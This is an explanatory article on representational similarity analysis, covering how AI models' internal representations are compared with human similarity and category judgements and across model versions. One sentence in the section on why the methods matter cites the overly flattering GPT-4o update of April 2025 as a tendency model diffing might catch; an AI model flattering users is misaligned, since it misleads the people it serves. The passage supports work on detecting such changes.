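# Comparing AI models' internal representations with human categories and across model versions

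## What it means to compare representations

Representational similarity methods compare how two systems arrange the same set of items. One system might be a person who sorts photographs of animals, and the other an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current image and language models, which turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The basic idea comes from psychology around 1970. Neuroscientists began applying it to brain recordings in the 2000s, and machine learning researchers now apply it to AI models. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) survey all three fields in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* and define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) lists other names for much the same thing,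 including latent space alignment, concept alignment and system alignment.

### Layers, vectors and the matching problem

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or sentence, in layers of units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before, using weights set during training, and passes on a single number, its activation. A layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. The same photograph has a different representation at every layer.

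A vector can be thought of as a point. Two numbers locate a point on a map, three locate a point in a room, and a thousand locate a point in a space that nobody can picture, but where distance works in the same way. Google DeepMind (2025) describes vision models as mapping images to points, with two images of sheep close together. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region in the same way, with one dimension for each neuron.

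Two models can't be compared by showing both of them a cat and checking whether the numbers match, for two reasons. First, the vectors often differ in length, since one model's layer may have several hundred units and another's several thousand. Second, even when the lengths agree, the seventh number in one vector has no particular relation to the seventh number in the other. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that this is true even when the same algorithm is trained twice on the same data. If the random starting values differ, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time. They conclude that the information about an item lies in its relations to all the other items. They also hold that a simple transformation connects the two sets of vectors. That may not be true of large networks, since Muttenthaler and colleagues cite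 work in which the random starting values alone could also change how the items are arranged relative to one another.

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models against brain recordings. A direct comparison required matching each unit of the model to a recorded cell or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). Nobody knows these matches in advance, and estimating them generally takes separate experimental data.

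### Comparing relations instead of numbers

The solution is to look at how items relate to one another within each system, then compare those relations across systems. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called this second-order isomorphism. Things that resemble each other should have internal representations that also resemble each other, but a mental image of a square need not be square.

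For example, suppose model A has two units and represents a robin as (0, 0), a penguin as (5, 0) and a mug as (0, 12). Model B has three units and represents the same items as (2, 7, 1), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 7, 13), respectively. Comparing the vectors number by number is pointless because the two models' units don't correspond in order. But the straight-line distances within each model are the same: 5 from robin to penguin, 12 from robin to mug and 13 from penguin to mug, so the two models arrange the three items identically.

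With more items, the distances are easier to read in a table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Here is one for five everyday things, again with invented figures, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (as different as possible).

| | robin | penguin | trout | mug | glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **robin** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **penguin** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
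| **trout** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **mug** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **glass** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

The diagonal is all zeros and the lower half mirrors the upper, so five items give ten separate values (for n items, n(n − 1)/2). The animals form one block and the drinking vessels another, and among the animals the two birds are closest to each other. The blocks are easy to see only because similar items are listed next to each other; shuffling the rows and columns would keep the same information but make it much harder to see.

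Suppose a model's table for the same items has 0.4 for trout and glass, perhaps because both are shiny. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the model's ten figures with the ten from people. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the other common measure, is similar but uses inner products instead of distances. Neither requires matching the units of one representation to those of the other.

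In an early application, recounted by Muttenthaler and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and co-workers showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition, and to people in a brain scanner. Electrodes and scanner voxels have no natural pairing, but the monkey and human dissimilarity matrices agreed well enough for the group to claim a common organisation across the two species.

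Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every distance between them unchanged, so a comparison based on those distances cannot detect the rotation. Researchers call this kind of deliberate insensitivity to a change an invariance. This invariance is desirable for most purposes, but it also means the comparison cannot show what is peculiar to a single unit.

The matrix also contains more information than a yes-or-no test of whether a system can tell two categories apart. Kriegeskorte and Kievit illustrate this with ten hypothetical arrangements of the same kinds of items. In one, the two categories form separate clusters and every item within a cluster remains distinct. In another, the clusters are equally separate, but the items within each are indistinguishable. A classifier would separate the two categories in both cases, though the second system has lost every distinction within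 a category, such as between kinds of bird.

### What people do when they categorise

Human categories also have this inner structure, and people make at least three kinds of judgement that bear on it. In a membership judgement, they decide whether something belongs to a category, for example that a penguin is a bird and a bat is not. In a typicality judgement, they rate how good an example it is. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people agree quite well about typicality, and that they rate a robin as a far better example of a bird than a penguin, although they know both are birds. In a similarity judgement, they compare two things without reference to a category, as when someone says that a mug is more like a glass than like a computer.

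Categories are graded because some members are more typical than others. People hesitate over marginal members, as many would over whether a tomato is a vegetable. Categories are also nested, since a robin is a bird, an animal and a living thing. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us*, people typically organise their knowledge in such levels, from "pet dog" up to "animal", and machine learning systems often fail to capture them. Robbins offers a plausible reason in *AI’s vision problem*. A model that learns only to label pictures has to find visual patterns that lead to "cat" or "elephant", but it doesn't need to learn how cats and elephants relate.

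A table of distances can represent much of this. Nested categories appear as blocks within blocks, and an item's distance from the centre of its category gives an estimate of how typical it is. But a single table cannot show how people's groupings change with their purpose. In Robbins's example, people put a coffee mug wherever it fits in a packing box but next to the other drinkware in a cupboard. Even for a fixed purpose, the human arrangement depends on whether one measures brain activity or explicit judgements. In a comparison that Kriegeskorte and Kievit reproduce, human inferior temporal cortex and people's explicit judgements both separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgements also separated human from non-human and man-made from natural, distinctions that the brain recordings did not emphasise.

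### Two questions, and what an answer rests on

Researchers use these methods to test whether an AI model groups things as people do and whether its grouping has changed since the last version. To answer the second question, they compare two versions of one model, or two checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training. This comparison doesn't require human data, and a model's grouping can change a great deal without becoming more or less similar to the human one.

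Either answer depends on four links, and a weak one spoils the rest.

The first link is the choice of items. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture nearly always go together, so a model that relies on texture and a person who relies on shape can produce much the same matrix. The second link is the readout, which is how a representation is obtained from each system, including which layer of the model is used and under what conditions people are tested. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that some networks behave like people under time pressure and unlike people who have time to look. The third link is the measure, the calculation that turns two sets of representations into a score. Different measures can support different conclusions about the same pair of systems. The last link is the inference from the score to a claim about the model, for example that it "has" the human concept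 of a bird. It is easiest to overreach here, since two systems can share an arrangement and still arrive at it by different computations. Muttenthaler and colleagues divide the procedure more finely, into data, systems, measurements, embeddings and an alignment function, but their scheme does not include this last inference.

### Why people want the answers

Some researchers think that a machine cannot learn what people value until it shares the concepts people use. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes this person knows about bike lanes might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

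The formal version uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer people's goals from their actions, usually assuming that they plan well and understand their surroundings correctly. In the simulation, a walker crosses a grid towards one of two goals. Some of the blocks in the way have passages through them, but some walkers don't realise this. Such a walker could reach the preferred goal in only one of three grids and settled for the other goal in the remaining two. The standard method gave a confident but wrong result, that the walker preferred the other goal. A method that also estimated what the walker understood inferred the preference correctly, and its results were much closer to the judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes.

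The paper also gives an upper limit on the loss from ignoring a person's misunderstanding. The limit is proportional to the largest possible reward, to the mismatch between the real surroundings and the person's idea of them, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on future rewards. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could cause a very large loss over long horizons. But the limit describes the worst case and gives little information about the usual loss. The "concepts" in this study are also a walker's beliefs about a map, and the study didn't compare a neural network's vectors with human judgements. The result therefore supports the general argument but doesn't show that a high similarity score would help.

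In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected people's value judgements of short descriptions of actions, along with similarity judgements of the same actions from people and several language models. They gave each simulated agent a fixed table of similarities, and the agent had to learn by trial which actions people approve of. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten of fifty actions. Agents whose tables resembled the human one learned faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. When an agent is penalised for stealing candy, for example, it also lowers its estimates for actions that are similar to stealing candy in its table. If the table is human-like, those are mostly actions that people also condemn.

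A second group has a more practical aim. Developers constantly release new versions of models, and ordinary tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare checking a new model to version control in software, where a programmer reviews only the code that has changed. They use crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models, to compare the models' internal representations and look for "unknown unknowns", new tendencies that no existing test covers. They suggest that such a comparison could have flagged the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release, though they did not test this.

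People also hope that more human-like representations will make models more reliable, but the evidence is mixed. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* acknowledges that some models with low alignment scores do better at image classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues also report a U-shaped relation, in which models very close to people or very far from them learned well from few examples, and those in between did worse.

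### Why shared representations do not mean shared values

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want or think right. Representational alignment concerns only how a system arranges things, and a high degree of it does not imply the other. The mathematics in Wynn and colleagues' paper makes this plain. They model the agent's predicted scores for new actions as

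ŷ = K\*ᵀK⁻¹y

where K holds the similarities among the actions on which the agent has had feedback, K\* the similarities between those actions and the new ones, and y the feedback itself, as scores above or below zero. The agent's representations enter through K and K\*, and the values enter only through y. Reverse the sign of every score in y and every prediction reverses too, while the similarities stay exactly as human as they were. An agent with a perfectly human arrangement of actions would learn cruelty from a cruel teacher as efficiently as it would learn kindness from a kind one. Wynn and colleagues themselves call representational alignment helpful "although not sufficient".

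Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *Concept Alignment* that people have much in common in how they conceive of the world but still disagree about values, often violently. They also warn that a match between representations does not guarantee that a model uses the concepts as humans do.

It is less settled whether the dependence runs in the other direction. *Concept Alignment* holds that shared concepts must come before shared values. In its example, an adult and a small child have to divide some juice fairly, but the child believes that the taller glass always holds more. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that representational alignment is not a prerequisite for aligned outputs. The two claims are compatible if the first is about learning values from people and the second is about matching their behaviour, which a system can sometimes do without human-like representations.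 On the evidence so far, "prerequisite" looks too strong. Wynn and colleagues found that agents with less human-like representations learned more slowly and did more harm while learning, but did not show that they were unable to learn.

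## Choosing the items and collecting human judgements

Researchers can record a model's activations directly, but to study human representations they have to show people some items, ask about them, and build a dissimilarity matrix from the answers. The matrix depends on the items, the question and the people.

### Six kinds of question

In a pairwise rating, a person sees two items and marks how alike they are, say from 1 to 7. The average rating is entered directly in the matrix. This takes many questions, since 100 items form 4,950 pairs. People also use the scale differently. Someone who has seen only animals so far may give a dog and a trout the lowest mark, and then has no lower mark left for a dog and a spoon.

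In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which identifies the most similar pair without a rating scale. Each answer gives little information, and 100 items form 161,700 triplets, so researchers ask about a sample of triplets and estimate the rest with a statistical model.

Sorting items into piles is quicker. One person's piles give only a yes or no for each pair, but the share of people who put two items in the same pile is a graded measure. In a spatial arrangement task, people drag pictures around a screen so that similar things lie close together, and placing twenty pictures gives 190 distances. However, a screen has only two dimensions, so a person who has used them for size and animacy cannot also show similarity in colour. Researchers can partly get around this by having people arrange many overlapping subsets.

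Typicality ratings and yes/no membership judgements give one number for each item in a category. They locate the category's centre and its edge, but they don't show how similar its members are to each other. A penguin and a hummingbird could both get low typicality ratings as birds without being much alike.

| Task | What it yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | a graded value for each pair | many pairs; people use the scale differently |
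| Odd-one-out triplet | the most similar pair of three | little information per answer |
| Sorting | same pile or not, for each pair | graded only after pooling people |
| Spatial arrangement | many distances at once | two dimensions per arrangement |
| Typicality rating | closeness to a category's centre | no relations between members |
| Yes/no membership | the category's boundary | coarse, except at the margin |

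In all of these tasks, people judge items that they will not then use for anything. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* that this misses much of what people do with their representations. They had 91 people deliver pictures as gifts to one of two cartoon dinosaurs, with feedback after each delivery. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the picture was. Each person saw 120 different pictures, yet accuracy was above chance and rose over the trials. A learning task like this shows which properties people can pick out when they need them for a new purpose. But the hidden rules came from dimensions that other researchers had derived from similarity judgements, so the learning results are not fully independent of such judgements.

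### The THINGS data

The largest collection of human similarity judgements for this purpose uses the odd-one-out task. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people online, about 380 each. The items were photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. According to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, the compilers of the THINGS database sampled these kinds from American English nouns for concrete things that can be pictured, mostly at the everyday level of "dog" or "car".

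The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even this dataset covers less than half a percent of them. Because the triplets are sampled at random, few contain three animals or three vehicles, and the data therefore distinguish a dog from a car much better than a dog from a wolf. Enlarging the dataset from 1.46 million choices improved these finer distinctions. Hebart and colleagues compared predictions from the smaller and larger datasets with eight existing sets of ratings made within single categories, and the larger dataset's predictions were closer on seven.

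The judgements are also about particular photographs. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that the model of these choices learned from one picture per object. If the picture showed a red apple, the model's representation of "apple" includes some redness that a green apple lacks.

### From triplet choices to dimensions

SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) converts triplet choices into a similarity matrix and suggests what the similarities are based on. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, using an early release of 1.45 million choices.

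Each object gets a list of numbers, all zero or above, and each number states how much of some property the object has. At the start the numbers are random and the properties have no names. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

Two objects are therefore similar to the extent that they both score high on the same properties. The model then converts similarities into choices. The probability that people pair i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

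P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

For example, suppose there are three properties, called animal, drinking and red. A robin scores (1.5, 0, 0.5), a penguin (1.5, 0, 0) and a red mug (0, 1.5, 1). The similarities are 2.25 for robin and penguin, 0.5 for robin and mug (both have some red) and 0 for penguin and mug. The formula gives a 78% chance that people reject the mug, 14% the penguin and 8% the robin.

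Fitting the model means adjusting all the lists until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. Written out as in *VICE* (2022), the paper on a related method, the quantity to minimise is

−log p(choices | X) + λ Σ |xᵢₖ|

where X holds all the lists. The second term charges a price, set by λ, for every number above zero. A property survives only if it explains enough choices to pay for itself, and properties that overlap tend to merge. To choose λ, Zheng and colleagues held back a tenth of the choices and took the value that predicted those best. They began with 90 dimensions. Many shrank almost to nothing, and they kept the remaining 49. A typical object had nonzero values on 14.

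Banning negative numbers makes the result easier to interpret. With negative values, two objects could come out as similar because both scored below zero on "animal", and large scores could cancel each other out. Without them, each dimension lists objects that share some property, and a researcher can name the property by looking at the objects with the highest scores. These names are the researcher's interpretation, so they are weaker evidence than the fit.

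To recover a dissimilarity matrix, researchers calculate the probability that people would choose each pair of objects as the most similar when a third object is added. They average this probability over every possible third object and subtract the result from one. Zheng and colleagues tested the similarities on 48 objects for which they had collected every possible triplet. They refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of those objects, and its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones.

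The number of dimensions is less certain. Eleven further runs from different random starts produced 47 to 50 dimensions, but on average only about 39 of them had a close match in another run. With 4.70 million choices, Hebart and colleagues found 66 dimensions, some of which were splits of earlier ones, such as "green" separating from "plant-related". Mahner, Lam and colleagues caution in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (2026) that too few dimensions can merge distinct properties, while too many can split a single property or fit noise. The similarities are therefore better established than any particular way of dividing them into dimensions, and it would be a mistake to say that people judge objects by 49 or 66 properties.

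The dimensions may also be only a convenient summary that nobody uses. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* reports a check of this using videos of actions. Twenty-one people who knew nothing about the model rated how typical each of 20 videos was of each of its 28 dimensions. The researchers illustrated the dimensions only with example videos. Similarities calculated from these ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the model. People can evidently recognise such dimensions when shown examples, but this doesn't prove that they rely on them when choosing the odd one out.

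### From similarity to category choice

Similarity judgements would be of little use for studying categories if the two were unrelated. The best-known formal link is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. In this model, people remember individual examples of each category and assign a new item to the category whose examples it resembles most. In the version set out in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, the calculation has three steps:

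dᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|

sᵢⱼ = exp(−c dᵢⱼ)

P(A | i) = Σ sᵢⱼ over A / (Σ sᵢⱼ over A + Σ sᵢⱼ over B)

The distance between item i and stored example j is the sum of their differences on each feature k, weighted by the attention wₖ that the person gives to that feature. The weights sum to 1. The exponential turns distance into similarity, and c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The chance of choosing category A is A's share of the total similarity.

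Suppose someone who knows two birds and two mammals sees a bat, which scores 1 for wings and 1 for fur. The figures here use c = 4, but the arithmetic works the same way for a pair of evenly weighted features with c = 8 or any other value.

| | Wings | Fur | Similarity to the bat, equal attention | Similarity to the bat, 80% of attention on fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.041 |
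| penguin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| mouse | 0 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.449 |
| horse | 0 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.091 |

With equal attention to each feature, the bat's similarities to the birds and to the mammals both total 0.185, and the person is as likely to call it a bird as a mammal. When 80% of the attention goes to fur, the total is 0.540 for the mammals and 0.068 for the birds, so the chance of "mammal" rises to 89%. The animals' features are the same in both cases, so two people, or a person and a model, could have identical features for every item and still sort the items differently.

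Other models explain this last step differently. In the prototype model, which *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* presents alongside Nosofsky's, people compare the new item with a single prototype of each category rather than with every stored example. A variant in *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect* also counts an item's dissimilarity to the other categories as evidence. *Is Generalization General?* explains that in Nosofsky's model, people extend a category more widely as they see more examples, because the summed similarity grows. A Bayesian theory by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths predicts that they extend it less widely, because if the category were broader, they should have seen examples from further out. Experiments have produced both results, depending on the task. Similarity clearly affects which category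 people choose, but no single formula predicts that choice from similarity in every setting.

### Where the assumptions fail

A dissimilarity matrix has one value for each pair, so it treats the difference between a and b as the same as the difference between b and a. If the values are distances, they must also obey the triangle inequality: the distance from a to c can't exceed the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human judgements break both rules.

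People preferred saying that North Korea is like China to saying that China is like North Korea. Tversky explained this with a model in which the similarity of a to b rises with the features they share and falls with the features only one of them has. The features that only a has carry more weight than those that only b has. Suppose the two countries share 5 features, North Korea has 1 of its own and China has 6. If each feature unique to the first-named country subtracts 0.5 and each feature unique to the other subtracts 0.1, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 3.9, and China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.1 = 1.9.

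Tversky argued that similarity judgements can violate the triangle inequality, because Jamaica resembles Cuba (both are Caribbean islands) and Cuba resembled Russia (both were communist), but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike.

Neither failure prevents most comparisons with models. Researchers can ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers, or use triplets, where neither item comes first. The resulting matrix is usable, but it discards the asymmetry, so it can't be used to test whether a model shares it. The triangle inequality matters less if the comparison uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities, because adding a large enough constant to every value makes any such table obey the inequality without changing the order. SPoSE doesn't need the inequality either, because it measures similarity with a dot product, which is not a distance. For example, if Jamaica is (2,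 0), Cuba (2, 2) and Russia (0, 2), then Cuba has a similarity of 4 to both Jamaica and Russia, while Jamaica and Russia have a similarity of 0 to each other.

Similarity judgements depend on context. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that "a is similar to b" means little until someone specifies in what respect. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport might group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, and no single grouping is the correct one.

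Some apparent effects of context can arise from fixed similarities between items. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people matched chrome with moonstone when the alternative was paper but not when it was tin. Fixed similarities can produce this result if chrome is more like tin than like moonstone, and more like moonstone than like paper. SPoSE can model such cases, but not changes in the similarities themselves. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. More people chose Sweden than Hungary when the third option was Poland, but many more chose Hungary than Sweden when it was Norway. Under a choice rule like SPoSE's, changing the third option would not have affected the relative chances of people choosing Sweden and Hungary.

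The THINGS researchers sample so many contexts that the effects of particular ones average out. Zheng and colleagues treat the third object in each triplet as a stand-in for the many situations in which someone might encounter the other two. This is a reasonable answer to Goodman if the question is about people's overall tendencies, but the result is an average over randomly chosen third objects and may not match any real situation. Researchers interested in a particular purpose should state it in the instructions or restrict the triplets to the relevant category. They can also let the weights on the dimensions vary, as in Nosofsky's model.

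Pooling answers from many people assumes that they share roughly one arrangement of the items. Zheng and colleagues treat both one person's inconsistency and disagreement between people as randomness. This is probably not harmless, because groups can differ systematically, and an average over two such groups could describe neither. Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Richard Nisbett found in 2004 that, given words such as "monkey", "panda" and "banana", Chinese participants more often paired items that go together, like the monkey and the banana, while Americans more often paired members of a category. Douglas Medin and colleagues reported in 1997 that landscapers, unlike taxonomists, sorted trees partly by their use in landscaping.

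The THINGS objects are another source of bias. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that basing the list on American English may distort the results. When groups of people differ, researchers usually build a separate matrix for each group and compare the model with all of them. Calling a model "human-like" on THINGS strictly means that it resembles the pooled choices of these online participants.

### How much agreement is possible

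People disagree with one another, and the same person can give different answers to the same question, so even a perfect model of the average person would make errors. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score a model could get despite this variation, and researchers calculate it in several ways.

If every participant supplies a full matrix, researchers can correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's and take the mean correlation as a lower bound. For the upper bound, they include the person in the average, which inflates the correlation because that person's quirks are then in both matrices. A model that scores between the two bounds predicts an individual about as well as the rest of the group does.

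Another method divides the data into random halves and correlates the two resulting matrices. This split-half correlation understates the reliability of the full dataset, since each half contains only half the data. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

r(full) = 2r / (1 + r)

With the Spearman-Brown correction, a split-half correlation of 0.60 becomes 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75, the expected correlation between this dataset and a second one of the same size. A noise-free model could score up to the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87, because only the human data in that comparison contain noise. Researchers should therefore specify which of these quantities they mean by "ceiling".

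For triplets, a model's score is the percentage of human choices it predicts correctly, and guessing gives one third. Zheng and colleagues estimated the ceiling, the highest score any model could reach, by asking about each of 1,000 triplets 25 times. If 15 of 25 people reject the same item, a model can predict at most 60% of the choices for that triplet. The average ceiling across the triplets that passed quality control was 67.3%. SPoSE scored 63.7%, almost nine tenths of the way from chance to the ceiling. The ceiling estimate is probably slightly high, because even if everyone guessed, the most common answer among 25 would usually get more than a third of the votes.

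Hebart and colleagues published ceilings of 67.67% to 68.91% for the THINGS choices. They also gave some people the same triplet twice, and the ceiling based on how consistently each person answered was 86.34%. That figure is an upper limit, because people saw the repeat only 16 to 20 triplets later and may have remembered their answer. Even so, the gap of about 18 points suggests that much of the apparent noise is stable differences between people, which a model can miss entirely and still reach the 68% ceiling.

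Simple agreement rates can mislead readers who don't know the rate expected by chance. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, people chose which of two wood samples was more like a third, and each triplet received four answers. All four answers agreed for 47% of triplets and three agreed for another 36%, so the paper counts people as consistent 83% of the time. But coin flips would produce at least three matching answers 62.5% of the time. The 47% is stronger evidence of consistency, since coin flips would produce four matching answers 12.5% of the time.

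### The choice of items can outweigh the result

Before building any matrix, researchers choose the condition set, meaning the items or categories to compare and how to group inputs into them. A noise ceiling is calculated with that choice fixed. Measuring the effect of the choice requires a case where the right arrangement is known independently, and Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) use vowels as such a case in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*.

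Khaous and Wisniewski used an acoustic reference that involves no human judgements. The vocal tract has resonances called formants, and the lowest two track the height of the tongue and how far back it sits. Plotting these two formants against each other places each vowel in its own region of a plane, so the distance between any two vowels can be measured from the recording. Khaous and Wisniewski took recordings in 15 languages, each with 5 to 28 vowel categories, averaged each system's representations of each vowel, and correlated the distances between these averages with the acoustic distances. They did this for 27 representations, including some from untrained networks and an image model that was not trained on sound.

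| What they compared with the acoustic reference | Median score |
|---|---|
| the reference itself | 0.99997 |
| 8 pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
| 3 standard spectral descriptions of sound, with no learning | 0.854 |
| 4 neural audio compressors | 0.842 |
| raw formant measurements | 0.757 |
| 9 untrained networks | 0.502 |
| 1 image model, run at two frame rates | 0.330 |

A simple spectral description scores 0.85 without any training, so the important measure is the small gap between its score and those of the trained models. Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories and recalculated the gap between one speech model and one spectral description. If two analysts each picked five categories at random, their gaps would differ by 0.146 on average. The gap they are trying to measure is only 0.0545, so one of them could easily report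 that the speech model is worse than the spectral description.

The number of categories had no measurable effect on the average gap, which moved by only 0.005 between five categories and 28. But individual draws varied less around that average when there were more categories. The standard deviation fell from 0.144 with five categories to 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty, so a larger set is still safer. Four statistics describing how well a subset covered the vowel space explained only about a tenth of the variation in the gap, so they could not replace the full list of categories.

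Merging categories also helped weak representations more than strong ones. When Khaous and Wisniewski reduced the 28 English categories to twelve, scores rose by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. Coarse categories leave out the fine distinctions that weak models get wrong. A strong speech model's lead over untrained versions of itself shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. The same could happen with objects if a researcher replaces forty kinds of animal with "bird", "fish" and "mammal".

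Which recordings were included also affected the results. Phoneticians often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language where the spectral description was ahead, raising the minimum vowel length from zero to 100 milliseconds reduced its lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

One further choice concerns the model and not the items. Many researchers report each model at its best-scoring layer. A speech model with 25 layers gets 25 attempts at a high score, while a spectral description gets one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this advantage accounted for 46% of the reported margin. They found the same problem with images of simple shapes. With each model at its best layer, untrained baselines challenged trained vision models in one of twelve comparisons, and with all models at the same relative depth they did so in five. (Statistical corrections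 for picking the best layer are a matter for the analysis of scores.)

The paper suggests that models can still be compared if enough categories are used. Two random draws of fourteen categories produced almost identical rankings of the 27 representations, with a correlation of 0.93. With five categories, the correlation fell to 0.54, or to 0.31 when the untrained and image-model controls were excluded. Rankings of languages were much less stable than rankings of models.

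Khaous and Wisniewski acknowledge that their results on which categories to include and how to merge them come only from English, and that they tested only the layer problem outside speech. The effect of grouping applies when each row of the matrix pools many inputs, not when each row is a single picture. They left some choices unexamined, such as how to normalise the representations. Their reference was highly reproducible, with a median split-half reliability of 0.997, but they note that a consistent measurement error would be just as reproducible. The size of the effect may be quite different for human judgements of objects, but the argument still applies, because no similarity measure can undo a choice that researchers made before applying it. They recommend listing every category in the comparison and repeating the analysis under different rules for which inputs to include.

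### When the items have a symmetry

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that the choice of items can also make two equally good systems look different. A set of stimuli has a symmetry if some transformation leaves the set as a whole unchanged. For example, if a set contains arrows pointing in every direction, turning them all by 45 degrees gives the same set.

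Two small networks could each represent an arrow's direction with four units. Each unit responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, more weakly as the arrow turns away from it, and not at all beyond 90 degrees. The preferred directions are north, east, south and west in network A, and are rotated by 45 degrees in network B, to northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest.

When both networks are shown arrows pointing north, east, south and west, each arrow activates a different unit in A with a value of 1, so the inner product of any two arrows is 0. In B, each arrow falls halfway between two preferred directions and activates both units at about 0.71. North and east both activate the northeast unit, so their inner product is 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. Opposite arrows share no unit, so their inner product is 0. A's similarity matrix therefore shows four unrelated items, while B's shows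 a ring in which neighbours are alike. But a later layer can recover the exact direction of any arrow from either network, so neither has more information than the other.

The usual invariance to rotation covers only rotations of the activation vectors, so it doesn't help here. The rotation applies to the arrows, and because the units cut off at zero, no rotation of the activation vectors can turn A's responses into B's.

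The effect also appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. By chance, the networks settled on different offsets, like A and B. Their similarity matrices varied with the offset, but their reconstruction errors showed no clear relation to it (a correlation of 0.03). The more two networks' offsets differed, the lower their CKA score tended to be (a correlation of −0.91).

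Adding units can shrink the problem quickly. If each unit keeps the same breadth of response, the similarity of neighbouring arrows varies by up to 0.5 with four units, about 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But training can bring the problem back, even in a large network. In one of their experiments, fifteen units gradually lined up along four directions, and the matrix kept changing as training continued.

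Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not think that researchers should abandon similarity matrices. Someone who wants to know whether each unit handles one direction or a mixture would want to see the difference between networks A and B. The two networks are also equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, which recognising an upright letter does not. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that the matrices of three standard image models also changed with the starting angle of rotated pictures, but they claim only that this can happen, not that it is common or important. To correct for the effect, researchers need to know which symmetry the stimuli have, and with ordinary photographs they often don't.

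## Reading out the model and computing a similarity score

A model represents a penguin differently at every layer, and often has a separate vector for each word or image patch, so researchers have to choose which vector to compare. They then have to choose a similarity measure. Either choice can change the result.

### Choosing a layer

Many researchers use the last hidden layer because the model computes its output directly from that layer. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) uses it in most of a large test of similarity measures. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of model with people's judgements of 360 rock photographs. For image classifiers, it uses the vector just before the final classification step.

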